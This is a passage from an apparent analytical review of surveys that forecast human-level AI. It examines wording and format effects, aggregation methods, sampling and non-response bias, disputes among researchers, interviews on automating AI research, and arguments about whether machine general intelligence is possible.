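Fixed-years questions also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022, and for narrower milestones. When the question specified 2043, the median respondent gave a 50 percent chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by that year. When respondents instead had to name the year when the chance would reach 50 percent, about 85 percent of them chose 2043 or earlier.

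Nobody has established why this happens, or which format gives more accurate forecasts. One possible reason is that people answering a fixed-probabilities question have to accept that the chance will reach 90 percent some day, while those answering a fixed-years question can enter zero every time. Respondents to the fixed-probabilities question could type "never", but AI Impacts did not suggest it and very few did. AI Impacts counted "never" as 100 million years, so four such answers among the 875 respondents would produce the mean answer of 457,000 years for a 90 percent chance of HLMI.

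Even some published AI researchers misunderstood the questions. Grace and colleagues discarded 555 of the 17,793 answers about milestones because they gave a lower probability for a later date than for an earlier one. That is impossible, since anything that has happened by the earlier date has also happened by the later one. They discarded another 117 in which the three probabilities added up to 100, apparently because people had divided 100 percent among the three dates.

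The format does not always matter. Dreksler and colleagues also used both formats in their 2024 survey on whether AI will have subjective experience, and found no significant difference between the forecasts (p = .882). When given a year, the median researcher put the chance at 25 percent by 2034 and 70 percent by 2100. When given a probability, the median years were 2030 for 10 percent, 2050 for 50 percent and 2100 for 90 percent.

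This is good evidence that fixed-years questions do not make every forecast later, but it does not refute the AI Impacts result, which has appeared in three surveys. The surveys covered different topics and used different dates. Dreksler and colleagues asked about the present, 2034 and 2100, so their respondents could give a high probability to a distant year. For HLMI, AI Impacts asked about dates no more than 40 years away.

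Their survey also shows that people can give answers they do not quite believe when asked a fixed-probabilities question. In a separate question, the median member of the public gave a 25 percent chance that AI would never have subjective experience. Someone who believes this cannot consistently name a year by which the chance of AI having it reaches 90 percent, but the members of the public who had to name one gave a median of 2075.

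### From three answers to one curve

AI Impacts fits a gamma curve to each person's three answers, then averages the curves' probabilities for each year.

In this example with invented numbers, Ann, Bela and Carla each say how many years they think it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, one for its shape and one for its scale. A very simple version fits these three people's answers almost perfectly. It puts the chance of HLMI within *t* years at 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the person's answer for 50 percent.

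| Invented respondent | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 23 years | Chance within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1.5 | 10 | 33 | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| Bela | 3 | 20 | 66 | 29% | 55% | 97% |
| Carla | 15 | 100 | 332 | 7% | 15% | 50% |
| Average | | | | 29% | 50% | 82% |

The average curve reaches 50 percent after 23 years, a figure none of the three people chose. The median of their answers is 20 years, and the mean is 43.

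Suppose Carla becomes far more sceptical and multiplies all her answers by ten, so that she gives 1,000 years for 50 percent instead of 100. The average curve now reaches 50 percent after 28 years, only five years later than before. But it takes about 740 years to reach 80 percent, compared with 87 before, because Ann and Bela's probabilities can lift the average to two thirds at most and any further rise has to come from Carla's.

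Something similar happened with FAOL. In Adamczewski's recomputation, the average curve does not reach 80 percent until 2843. He also found that the respondents' fitted probabilities for 2080 and 2100 formed two large clusters, one near zero and the other near 100 percent. The published date of 2116 therefore falls between people who thought full automation by then was nearly certain and people who thought it was nearly impossible. The HLMI answers also varied widely but did not divide so sharply.

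An alternative is to take the median probability for each year instead of the mean. In the example, that would be Bela's curve, which reaches 50 percent after 20 years and 80 percent after 46, however sceptical Carla is. Adamczewski prefers the median, mostly for convenience, and has very low confidence that it is an improvement. Neither method is clearly right, because a minority of firm doubters can delay the later part of the forecast by centuries under the mean, while the median can leave them out entirely.

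He also criticizes the gamma curve, which has only two adjustable numbers and so can pass through any two of a person's points but usually not all three. The fit was extremely poor in more than 15 percent of cases. One respondent gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98 percent. When he replaced the gamma curves with ones that pass through every point, however, the overall forecast hardly changed, so the choice of curve has little effect on the published dates.

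Adamczewski also proposes merging the HLMI and FAOL answers, with equal weight, into one forecast of when machines will be able to do everything. His preferred methods give a 20 percent chance by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. He argues that readers will remember only one number, and that separate results let them pick the one they like. He found seven academic articles that cited either date, of which six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. His worry is justified, but the year 2073 is no sounder than the two dates behind it. It depends on giving equal weight to two questions that people understood very differently, which a reader who saw only the merged date would not know.

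### Percentages and odds

The largest wording effect on record comes from a 2023 Forecasting Research Institute test about human extinction. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025), an article on an online forum, reports the figures. When people stated the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5 percent. When they stated it as "1 in X", after seeing examples of unlikely events, the median was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times smaller.

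Bouchard does not say who these people were, but according to Grace and colleagues they were college graduates from the general population, not AI researchers or superforecasters. The experiment also changed more than the answer format. According to Grace, the people who answered in odds had first read examples, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and these may have affected their answers more than the format did.

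Grace doubts that her own respondents say 5 percent when they mean something tiny. A person who thinks the chance is one in a million and wants to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1, not 5. Many researchers also gave 10 percent or more, which is hard to explain as a clumsy way of writing a tiny number. Those who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or higher figures, although they had presumably come across other unlikely events. She adds that the effect has been seen only once, and that answers in odds are not necessarily more accurate.

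These are reasonable points, but her survey cannot settle the matter. AI Impacts varied its questions about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, asking in one version about AI advances in general, in another about people's inability to control AI, and in a third about the next 100 years. The medians were all 5 or 10 percent, which shows that the answers are fairly stable when the described event changes. But AI Impacts asked for a percentage every time, so the survey doesn't test how researchers would answer if they had to use odds.

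The answers were also slightly inconsistent. 51 percent of respondents gave extinction through loss of control at least a 10 percent chance, while 47 percent gave extinction from AI advances in general that chance. The first cannot be more likely than the second, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction.

The odds experiment is less relevant to forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. Examples such as lightning strikes shift people's answers towards very small numbers, but few researchers think the chance of HLMI this century is very small.

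### Asking experts what other experts will say

Bouchard mainly criticised the LEAP question whose results the Forecasting Research Institute first reported as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. The organisers described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios up to the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would later choose each one as the best match for what had happened.

Bouchard compared this with an election. A candidate who is forecast to get 55 percent of the vote might well have a 90 percent chance of winning, not a 55 percent chance. Similarly, an expert who predicted that 23 percent of the panel would choose the rapid scenario might be nearly certain of that figure or might be guessing.

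The pseudonymous blogger titotal gives an example in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, slightly simplified here. An expert believes that rapid progress has a 23 percent chance. She expects 90 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20 percent to choose it even if it does not. Her best prediction of the share choosing "rapid" is then 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20, or about 36 percent. On the same assumptions, an expert who predicted a share of 23 percent would be giving rapid progress only about a 4 percent chance.

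Hardly anyone does such calculations in the middle of a long survey. The scenario descriptions filled three and a half pages, and one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread the question. Some panelists probably gave their own probability of rapid progress and others a predicted share of votes, and nobody can now tell the two kinds of answer apart.

The institute corrected its report within three weeks of the first criticism, but that cannot repair the answers of people who misunderstood the question.

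The organisers asked experts to predict the panel's vote because a vote can be counted. People may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, which would leave no agreed fact against which to score a direct forecast. Ezra Karger of the institute added that the method separates an expert's own stubbornness from what the expert expects of others. In reply, titotal pointed out that one number cannot measure both an expert's view of AI and their expectations of the panel. An answer of 50 percent could come from someone unsure about AI or from someone who thinks the panel will vote at random. The proposed remedy was to ask experts directly for the probability of each scenario, and to add a separate question about the panel that can be scored later. This seems right, and it would take only a little more of the panelists' time.

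Bouchard also complained that the scenarios left out panelists who thought progress might stall. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots could load the dishwasher in some homes. The label "slow" may have led panelists to treat considerable progress as the minimum. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the LEAP report, replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, and that a few of them thought the slow scenario had already come true. Showing half of a panel a scenario in which AI stagnates could settle the dispute, but without such a test the size of the effect is unknown.

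### Questions that assume HLMI will exist

Thomas Dietterich objected to the 2023 AI Impacts survey because several questions required respondents to assume HLMI would be built. The main one began with the assumption that HLMI "will at some point exist" and asked how good or bad its long-run effects would be.

Grace and colleagues describe the instruction as an assumption for the sake of the question. People can answer a conditional question without accepting the condition. The main danger is that readers forget the condition. If a researcher thinks HLMI has a 50 percent chance of ever existing, and a 10 percent chance of a terrible outcome if it does, the overall chance of a terrible outcome from HLMI is 5 percent, not 10.

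The three extinction questions described above did not ask respondents to assume HLMI. Their median answers were 5 and 10 percent, close to the 5 percent that respondents gave for "extremely bad" outcomes when they had to assume it. The assumption therefore does not seem to have caused the researchers' worries about catastrophe.

Grace has also responded to the broader suspicion that such questions drive sceptics away. About 95 percent of those who answered anything in 2023 reached the end of the survey, and people skipped very few questions. But respondents could not skip the question that began with the assumption, so the fact that they all answered it does not show that they accepted it. Another 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing. Grace thinks many of them probably left before the third page, where the survey first mentioned extinction, but their reasons are unknown. A few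 researchers who shared Dietterich's objection could be missing without noticeably changing the completion rate.

### Wording in public polls

The best way to measure a wording effect in a poll is to split the sample at random and give each half a different version of the question. Two of the experiments above did this with ordinary people. College graduates gave very different chances of extinction depending on whether they answered in percentages or odds, but the American adults in Dreksler and colleagues' survey gave similar forecasts for AI subjective experience in both formats. Neither experiment was about whether people like AI or expect it to reach human level.

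Comparisons between separate polls are weaker evidence, because the polls differ in more than their wording. Grace and colleagues compare three American polls from 2023 about AI and jobs. Gallup found that 75 percent of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Harvard CAPS/Harris found that 68 percent were concerned about "mass unemployment", and YouGov found that 50 percent were concerned about the "replacement of jobs". Among AI researchers, 47 percent saw reason for substantial or extreme concern that near-full automation would leave most people economically powerless.

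Grace and colleagues suggest that fewer people agree when the question describes something more severe. This fits the first and last figures but not the two in the middle, since mass unemployment is surely worse than the replacement of some jobs. Another difference is that Gallup asked what people expected, while the others asked what worried them. But differently worded questions about misinformation got similar answers. About 80 percent of people in the Harvard CAPS/Harris poll were concerned, as were 85 percent in the YouGov poll and 86 percent of the researchers.

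### Which findings survive a change of wording

The answers vary too much with the wording to support a single date for human-level AI. Adamczewski's raw figures include two forecasts for 2073, fifty years after the 2023 survey. When AI Impacts asked about tasks, gave a probability and asked for the year, the median researcher expected the chance of HLMI to reach 90 percent by 2073. When it asked about occupations, gave the year and asked for the probability, the median researcher put the chance of FAOL by 2073 at 10 percent. The groups were drawn at random from the same population and answered in the same month.

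The shift towards earlier dates between 2022 and 2023 is much more robust. It appeared for both HLMI and FAOL, and a change in the mix of formats cannot explain it. Grace and colleagues found that, among people who answered fixed-probabilities questions, the 50 percent date moved about 12 years closer for HLMI, with a margin of error from 8 to 17 years, and about 38 years closer for FAOL, with a margin from 13 to 62. The evidence is weaker for specific tasks, because only 7 of the 32 showed a statistically significant shift, all towards earlier dates.

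Such comparisons work only if the question stays the same. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) also uses the abbreviation HLMI, but its respondents forecast when machines would be able to do "almost all economically relevant tasks", an easier target. If a later survey used that target and got an earlier date, we couldn't tell whether researchers had changed their minds or answered a different question. Even asking about occupations instead of tasks changed the date forecast in 2023 by 69 years, about five times as much as HLMI forecasts changed over the year in which ChatGPT appeared.

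## Does it matter who is asked?

Researchers' answers to the same question can differ by decades depending on where they studied. In 2016, AI Impacts asked when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) report in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* that respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave it an even chance of arriving within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America. A survey with a larger share of respondents who had studied in Asia would have produced an earlier date.

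### Who gets the invitation and who replies

A sampling frame is the list of people a pollster can invite. AI Impacts builds its frame from people who have published at leading AI venues. In 2016 it contacted 1,634 authors from two conferences, and 21 percent replied. In 2023 it collected about 21,800 names from six venues and found email addresses for 92 percent of them. About 8 percent of the emails bounced, which left 18,459 people. Of these, 2,778 (15 percent) took part.

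This response rate is normal for a large survey. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys. The median response rate was 26 percent, and the analysis suggests a rate of about 10 percent for surveys that invite more than 20,000 people.

The sampling frame leaves out some experts. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained to Scientific American that it omits FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on AI and ethics. It also omits company researchers who don't publish. Researchers from the four venues added in 2023 gave forecasts that differed from the others' by only about three months for HLMI, and by about six years for the full automation of labour. But the new venues were general AI venues like the old ones, and ethics researchers might differ more.

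Non-response bias arises when the people who reply hold different views from those who don't. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* suggests that the least speculative researchers may ignore the survey because they think the subject is stupid. Mitchell ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers who want her to do more work. If everyone who ignored the survey had a reason like hers, the low response rate would introduce little bias.

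AI Impacts tried to attract people regardless of their opinions. Its emails described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and it offered everyone $50 after payment clearly raised the response rate in a trial. But the emails also linked to the earlier surveys and named some of the organisers, so anyone curious could work out what the questions would be about.

Grace and colleagues then looked up public information on 369 people who had replied in 2023 and 589 who had not. Industry researchers were 61 percent as common among those who replied as among those who did not, and women were 66 percent as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to reply as the average invited author, and people in Asia were 84 percent as likely.

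Most of these imbalances probably made little difference to the forecasts. Of the characteristics Grace and colleagues checked, they found only region to be linked to HLMI dates. Respondents who studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. They made up 39 percent of respondents whose region is known, and if they were underrepresented to the degree described above, their true share would be about 46 percent. Correcting for this would make the average date less than a year earlier.

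The 2016 check found a clearer difference in seniority. People who did not reply averaged 11.1 years in the field and 4,528 citations, compared with 8.6 years and 2,741 citations for those who did. Grace and colleagues call these differences small, though they are statistically significant. They matter less because neither seniority nor citations predicted the HLMI dates given by those who replied.

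None of these checks can show what the non-respondents, who are the majority, think about HLMI, because researchers' opinions are not on record as their citation counts are. If a share *p* of respondents holds a view, a share *q* of non-respondents holds it, and the response rate is *r*, then the share among everyone invited is *rp* + (1 − *r*)*q*. In 2023, 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes from HLMI, such as human extinction. With a response rate of 15 percent, the share among all invited researchers is 5.7 percent plus 0.85 times the unknown *q*. This share could in principle be anywhere from 6 to 91 percent. Such extremes are very unlikely, but if only 28 percent of non-respondents held this view, the overall figure would fall from 38 to about 30 percent, and comparing citations or gender would not reveal the difference.

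### The dispute of 2016

The best-known dispute about whom to ask began with Müller and Bostrom's survey, which Bostrom used in his book *Superintelligence*. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, suspected that leading researchers would be more cautious than the survey's respondents. In March 2016 the AAAI sent an anonymous one-question poll on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, researchers honoured for long and significant contributions to the field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the poll quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when we would achieve it. Eighty Fellows (41 percent) replied.

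| Answer | Share | Number of Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* on 20 September 2016, under the headline *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. He added the last two answers together to get 92.5 percent, and Inverse repeated that figure as the share of experts who thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away or would never come. Etzioni described 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat.

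The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, pointing out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Müller and Bostrom had asked about one, and more than half of the highly cited researchers who answered them saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity.

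Dafoe and Russell also argued that the two surveys agreed about dates. More than half of Müller and Bostrom's respondents had given a date more than 25 years away for a 50% chance of human-level AI, and superintelligence would take longer still. Russell himself had chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll, and was surprised to find his answer used as evidence that he wasn't worried. Bostrom had written that the survey medians gave too little weight to late dates, and that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near. Dafoe and Russell added that people worry about climate change even though much of the harm is decades away.

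They joked that the headline could equally have been that 75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is "inevitable". That headline would also be too strong, since someone can expect a thing to happen without thinking it is inevitable.

Etzioni answered on 2 November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said all three of them agreed that data were needed and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He left their differences over "the details" for time to settle, and did not explain how a question about dates could measure fear.

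Dafoe and Russell were right about the conclusion, but Etzioni's suspicion about the sample had some merit. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) noted that Müller and Bostrom's largest group came from meetings on artificial general intelligence, and that people at those meetings were the most likely to reply. In early 2017, Walsh asked 200 authors from two broad AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of the news site The Conversation about Müller and Bostrom's version of HLMI, which covers most professions but not all.

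| Respondents | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics experts (Walsh) | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| AI experts (Walsh) | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Readers of The Conversation (Walsh) | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |
| Müller and Bostrom's respondents | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Müller and Bostrom's experts gave dates closer to those of Walsh's readers than to those of his experts. Their date for a 50 percent chance was two decades earlier than the AI authors' date. Walsh's figures also have weaknesses. He gives no response rates, and his respondents chose from a short list whose last three options were 2100, "after 2100" and "never", so 2109 and 2118 are very rough. The readers had chosen to fill in a survey linked from an article about a poker-playing AI, and most had degrees, so they don't represent the public.

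Walsh also criticized Etzioni's poll, calling its question "rather ambiguous" because it did not say how likely superintelligence had to be by the chosen date. He observed that if the Fellows were thinking of near-certainty, their answers look much like Müller and Bostrom's results for a 90 percent chance. The main difference is that 25 percent of the Fellows answered "never", compared with 16.5 percent in Müller and Bostrom's survey, perhaps because a machine smarter than the best humans is harder to build than one that matches a typical human.

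Walsh's experts gave dates close to those in Grace and colleagues' 2016 forecast, which came from machine learning researchers, but they were asked about an easier target. Walsh's question covered most professions, whereas Grace and colleagues' covered all tasks. Because an easier target should be reached sooner, the similar dates suggest that Walsh's experts were more sceptical than the machine learning researchers. Grace and colleagues instead took them as a sign that their forecast also held outside machine learning. They called Walsh's question "almost identical" to their own, although elsewhere in the same paper they describe their definition as more demanding.

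### Region, profession and forecasting record

Even after Grace and colleagues adjusted for gender, citations, seniority and question format, North American researchers in 2016 expected to wait nearly three times as long for HLMI as Asian researchers did. The gap was smaller in years for individual jobs, but it nearly vanished only for truck drivers, whom Asian respondents expected machines to be able to replace in 10.2 years and North Americans in 10.6. The figures were 10 and 20 years for retail salespeople, 31 and 41 for surgeons, and 104 and 169 for every occupation.

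The gap reappeared in 2022 and 2023, but nobody has explained it. The surveys recorded where people took their first degree, and many of those who studied in Asia now work elsewhere, so the cause could be their upbringing, their training or the research communities they belong to.

Safety researchers are harder to compare with other academics, because no survey described here asked both groups the same question about dates. Grace and colleagues list forecasts by two prominent writers on AI safety. Ajeya Cotra's median year for advanced AI was 2040, and Holden Karnofsky's was 2060, the same year that AI researchers as a whole gave in 2022. Two forecasts are too few to show whether safety researchers as a group expect advanced AI sooner.

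Estimates of risk vary with who is asked. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the average estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe was 24 percent among people at the meetings on artificial general intelligence, 18 percent among the philosophers and theorists, 8 percent among the most cited AI researchers, and 6 percent among the Greek AI researchers. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 9 percent among people who had thought a lot about the question and 5 percent among those who had thought little about it.

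Another comparison from 2023 is less reliable. In one table, 71 percent of those who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10 percent chance, compared with 34 percent of those who had thought little. The next table puts the median at 5 percent for both those who had thought more and those who had thought less. The tables cannot both be right if they describe the same people. Even a reliable difference would not show that thinking about a danger makes people worry, since people who are already worried think about it more. The same problem affects any survey of safety researchers, many of whom took the job because they were already concerned.

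Superforecasters disagree with experts mainly about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues summarise, 88 superforecasters gave a median chance of 0.38 percent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The AI experts said 3 percent, and 15 specialists in threats to humanity's survival said 4.75 percent. In spring 2026, though, the LEAP panel asked when its members would agree that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave a slightly earlier year than the experts. Superforecasters therefore seem to doubt that AI will kill everyone, but not that it will become very capable.

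Differences between individuals are larger than any of these gaps. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites the AI researchers Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at practically zero.

### Twenty-five interviews at companies and universities

Large surveys provide little information about the views of people at the few companies that build the most advanced systems. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at "frontier companies", the study's term for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and four others used to work at one. Nine were academics, from PhD students to professors. The rest worked at large technology firms, a start-up and nonprofits.

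The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and were about AI that does AI research. Such systems might design better successors, which would design even better ones, until progress no longer required human researchers. Some researchers expect this "intelligence explosion".

The participants agreed on a good deal. Seventeen described a similar path, from coding assistants to systems that do research by themselves. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could keep improving itself, though 16 doubted explosive growth because of technical limits, such as computing power or data.

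The company researchers and the academics disagreed about how hard the path to human-level AI would be. Most of the company researchers thought the path was clear and that steady improvement would be enough. The academics' views varied more, and several expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. One PhD student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can recognise such an idea in advance.

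Every company researcher reported regular discussion of self-improving AI at work, and some said their leaders encouraged it. Academics often had not thought much about the idea. One said that anyone who raised it at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

Not everyone fitted the pattern. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, while a company scientist expected gradual change that had already begun and would be easy to observe.

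The study cannot show how common these views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 of them, about 14 percent, took part. They found seven through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through related conference workshops and ten through recommendations and personal contacts. They deliberately looked for people who disagreed, which helps in collecting arguments but makes percentages unreliable. Most of the academics came to the researchers' attention because they were interested in the subject, so a typical professor might be even less engaged with it.

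How the answers were sorted is another weakness. One author developed the categories alone. For the charts that compare groups, Field and colleagues had Anthropic's AI model Claude classify each transcript, and their sample prompt includes the participant's type of employer, which they could easily have left out. The label "academia" at the top may make Claude more likely to classify an ambiguous answer as sceptical. The quotations support a divide, but its size is uncertain.

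The 2023 AI Impacts survey, with over a hundred times as many respondents, found no such divide on related questions. Researchers in industry and academia both gave a median 5 percent chance of human extinction, and Grace and colleagues do not report a difference between the two groups on when HLMI will arrive. The results may still be compatible, because "industry" covers far more than five companies and neither question was about explosive growth.

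### Why company researchers might think differently

One possible reason for the gap is that company researchers see new systems earlier. One former company researcher said that people inside had watched the models improve for years and had seen one argument after another against further progress proved false. In the year after ChatGPT's release, AI Impacts' respondents also moved their forecasts much earlier, which makes this explanation plausible. It implies that academics should catch up once the systems are public. But the gap could also grow. Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected a public release.

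Money may also influence people's answers. Some of the more sceptical participants said that companies dependent on investors have reason to exaggerate. Anonymous interviews may not remove this bias, because people can sincerely believe what suits their employer. Academics have incentives too. A professor said that people in universities who don't criticise seem to know too little, and a company researcher thought that academics feared losing funding if they discussed such ideas.

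Participants at the companies said that "deep believers" often leave universities to join them. If so, the divide between companies and universities would exist even if working at a company changed nobody's mind, and each such move would widen it.

Different definitions explain less here than in comparisons between surveys, because Field and colleagues gave everyone the same definitions. They still left some room for confusion by counting any AI that could "meaningfully contribute" to developing advanced models. One participant could be thinking of a useful coding assistant and another of a machine that replaces the whole research team.

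Access and self-selection seem the most likely main causes, but 25 interviews from a single period are not enough to tell them apart. To do that, researchers would have to question the same people before and after they join or leave a company. A change in views after the move would suggest access or money, while views that already differed before it would suggest self-selection. The four former employees had mixed views, which fits either explanation.

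### What a list of signatures can show

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned of "a real risk" that automated AI research will speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that progress. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

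The signatures are strong evidence of the signers' own views, because the signers put their names to a warning about their own industry, while survey respondents are anonymous and lose nothing by answering carelessly. The list also shows that leaders of several competing companies share the concern.

The statement doesn't show what share of AI researchers agree with it, because it doesn't give the number of people who could have signed. As a hypothetical example, the signers would be 12 percent of the employees who had the chance if there were 10,000 of them, but 2 percent if there were 50,000.

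Even if we knew how many people could have signed a statement, we could not tell what share of them agreed with it, because some who did not sign may have agreed. Some will not have seen the statement, and others may have disliked one sentence or preferred not to take a public position. Some who signed may have done so more readily because their boss had. A survey with a 15 percent response rate has a similar problem, because the views of those who did not respond are unknown, but its organisers know how many people they asked, and people who disagree can say so.

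The profession is also much larger than the group that could sign the statement. Only employees of leading AI companies were eligible, which excluded the academics who were more doubtful in the interviews. The signatures are a poor measure of opinion among AI researchers because they leave out everyone outside those companies and any employees who disagreed.

The signatories did not all endorse the same forecast. The statement gives no date or probability, and says only that the companies believe they "could be close" to automating AI research. Shengjia Zhao of Meta commented that the companies were very close to AI that could exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Laura Weidinger of Google began her comment more cautiously, with "If it's true that AI will be as transformational as electricity". John Schulman of Thinking Machines signed partly to make it widely known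 that coordination might be needed. A person who thought human-level AI was decades away could still support the request, because the tools would take a long time to build.

Surveys can measure how widely the concern in public statements about AI risk is shared. In May 2023 many prominent AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Five months later, 58 percent of respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave extremely bad outcomes from high-level machine intelligence at least a 5 percent chance. The other 42 percent gave a lower figure, and a list of signatures would not have recorded their views.

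## Why do researchers disagree?

Critics of human-level AI differ in how much they rule out. The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith hold that no machine will ever have general intelligence. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five colleagues accept that human-level AI is possible in principle, but say they have proved that training a machine on human behaviour cannot feasibly produce it. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, doubts that language models are enough to achieve it. Other researchers expect today's methods to succeed and disagree mainly about when.

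### Can a machine do what a brain does?

The usual argument for possibility starts from the brain. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, an article from 2010, discusses a version with four steps:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI, meaning human-level intelligence.
4. So, unless something prevents it, there will be AI before long.

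Emulating a brain means reproducing its workings in a computer. Chalmers counts anything within centuries as soon enough. The second step is the weak point, because it is a forecast about technology and does not follow from the brain being a machine. *Emulation Argument For Human-Level AI*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, includes another disputed premise, that an emulated brain would be conscious or that intelligence does not need consciousness. This premise matters less for the surveys, because their definitions mention only what machines can do.

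In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) set out, in order to attack it, an argument from physics that human-level AI is possible. The argument starts from the premise that the brain is a finite physical system that changes according to physical laws. In quantum mechanics, a closed system changes over a time *t* according to the operator *U*(*t*) = e^(−i*Ht*/ħ), where *H* describes the system's energy and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. The physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal quantum computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. If he is right, such a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does.

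Landgrebe and Smith reply that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, not a theorem. They add that the simulation would need *H* and the starting state of roughly 10^26 particles, and would have to include an environment that constantly exchanges energy and information with the brain. Nobody can measure all that. This is an obstacle to copying a particular brain, but an engineer who wants a machine with human abilities may not need a copy. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so they agree that a purely physical thing can be intelligent. The physical argument makes it hard to call human-level AI impossible in principle, but it doesn't show how to build it or when it will arrive.

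### Skill and context

In *What Computers Can't Do*, published the same year as Michie's poll, Hubert Dreyfus argued that AI researchers relied on at least one of four unproven assumptions: that the brain works with on-off switches, that the mind follows formal rules, that all knowledge can be expressed in formal terms, and that the world consists of independent facts that symbols can represent.

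Dreyfus countered that people may reason step by step with clear symbols when they stop to solve a hard puzzle, but they recognise a face or find the right thing to say by sizing up the situation at once. To do this, he said, they draw on a background of goals, bodily experience and culture that they could never write down. He concluded that programs made of symbols and rules would never have this background.

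Dreyfus was criticizing the AI of his time, in which programmers wrote the rules. Training a neural network instead adjusts millions or billions of numbers until its outputs fit the examples, and nobody has to state what the network has learned. So Dreyfus could be right that skill is not a list of rules, and a machine could still learn it from examples. He and his brother Stuart knew of this alternative, and their paper *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* describes two opposed visions of computers that go back to the early 1950s. The part of his argument that still applies is about bodies and goals, and it is a reason to doubt that a machine can learn everything from text.

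### Complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith argue from the limits of mathematics. They describe a complex system as one that keeps evolving, never settles into equilibrium, depends on its context and has no stable set of possible states. They count people and their surroundings as such systems. Computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models. Landgrebe and Smith argue that mathematics can model complex systems only partly, and conclude that no computer can reproduce what those systems do.

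The main technical idea is ergodicity. In an ergodic process, watching one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. An example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5 percent a round. But someone who starts with $100, plays 100 rounds and wins half of them ends up with about 52 cents, because a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 0.9.

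Training a machine learning system minimises its average error on past examples. A low error indicates good results later only if the later cases come from the same distribution. Some researchers argue that human life keeps producing situations that no earlier sample covers, so a low training error doesn't show that a system will handle them well.

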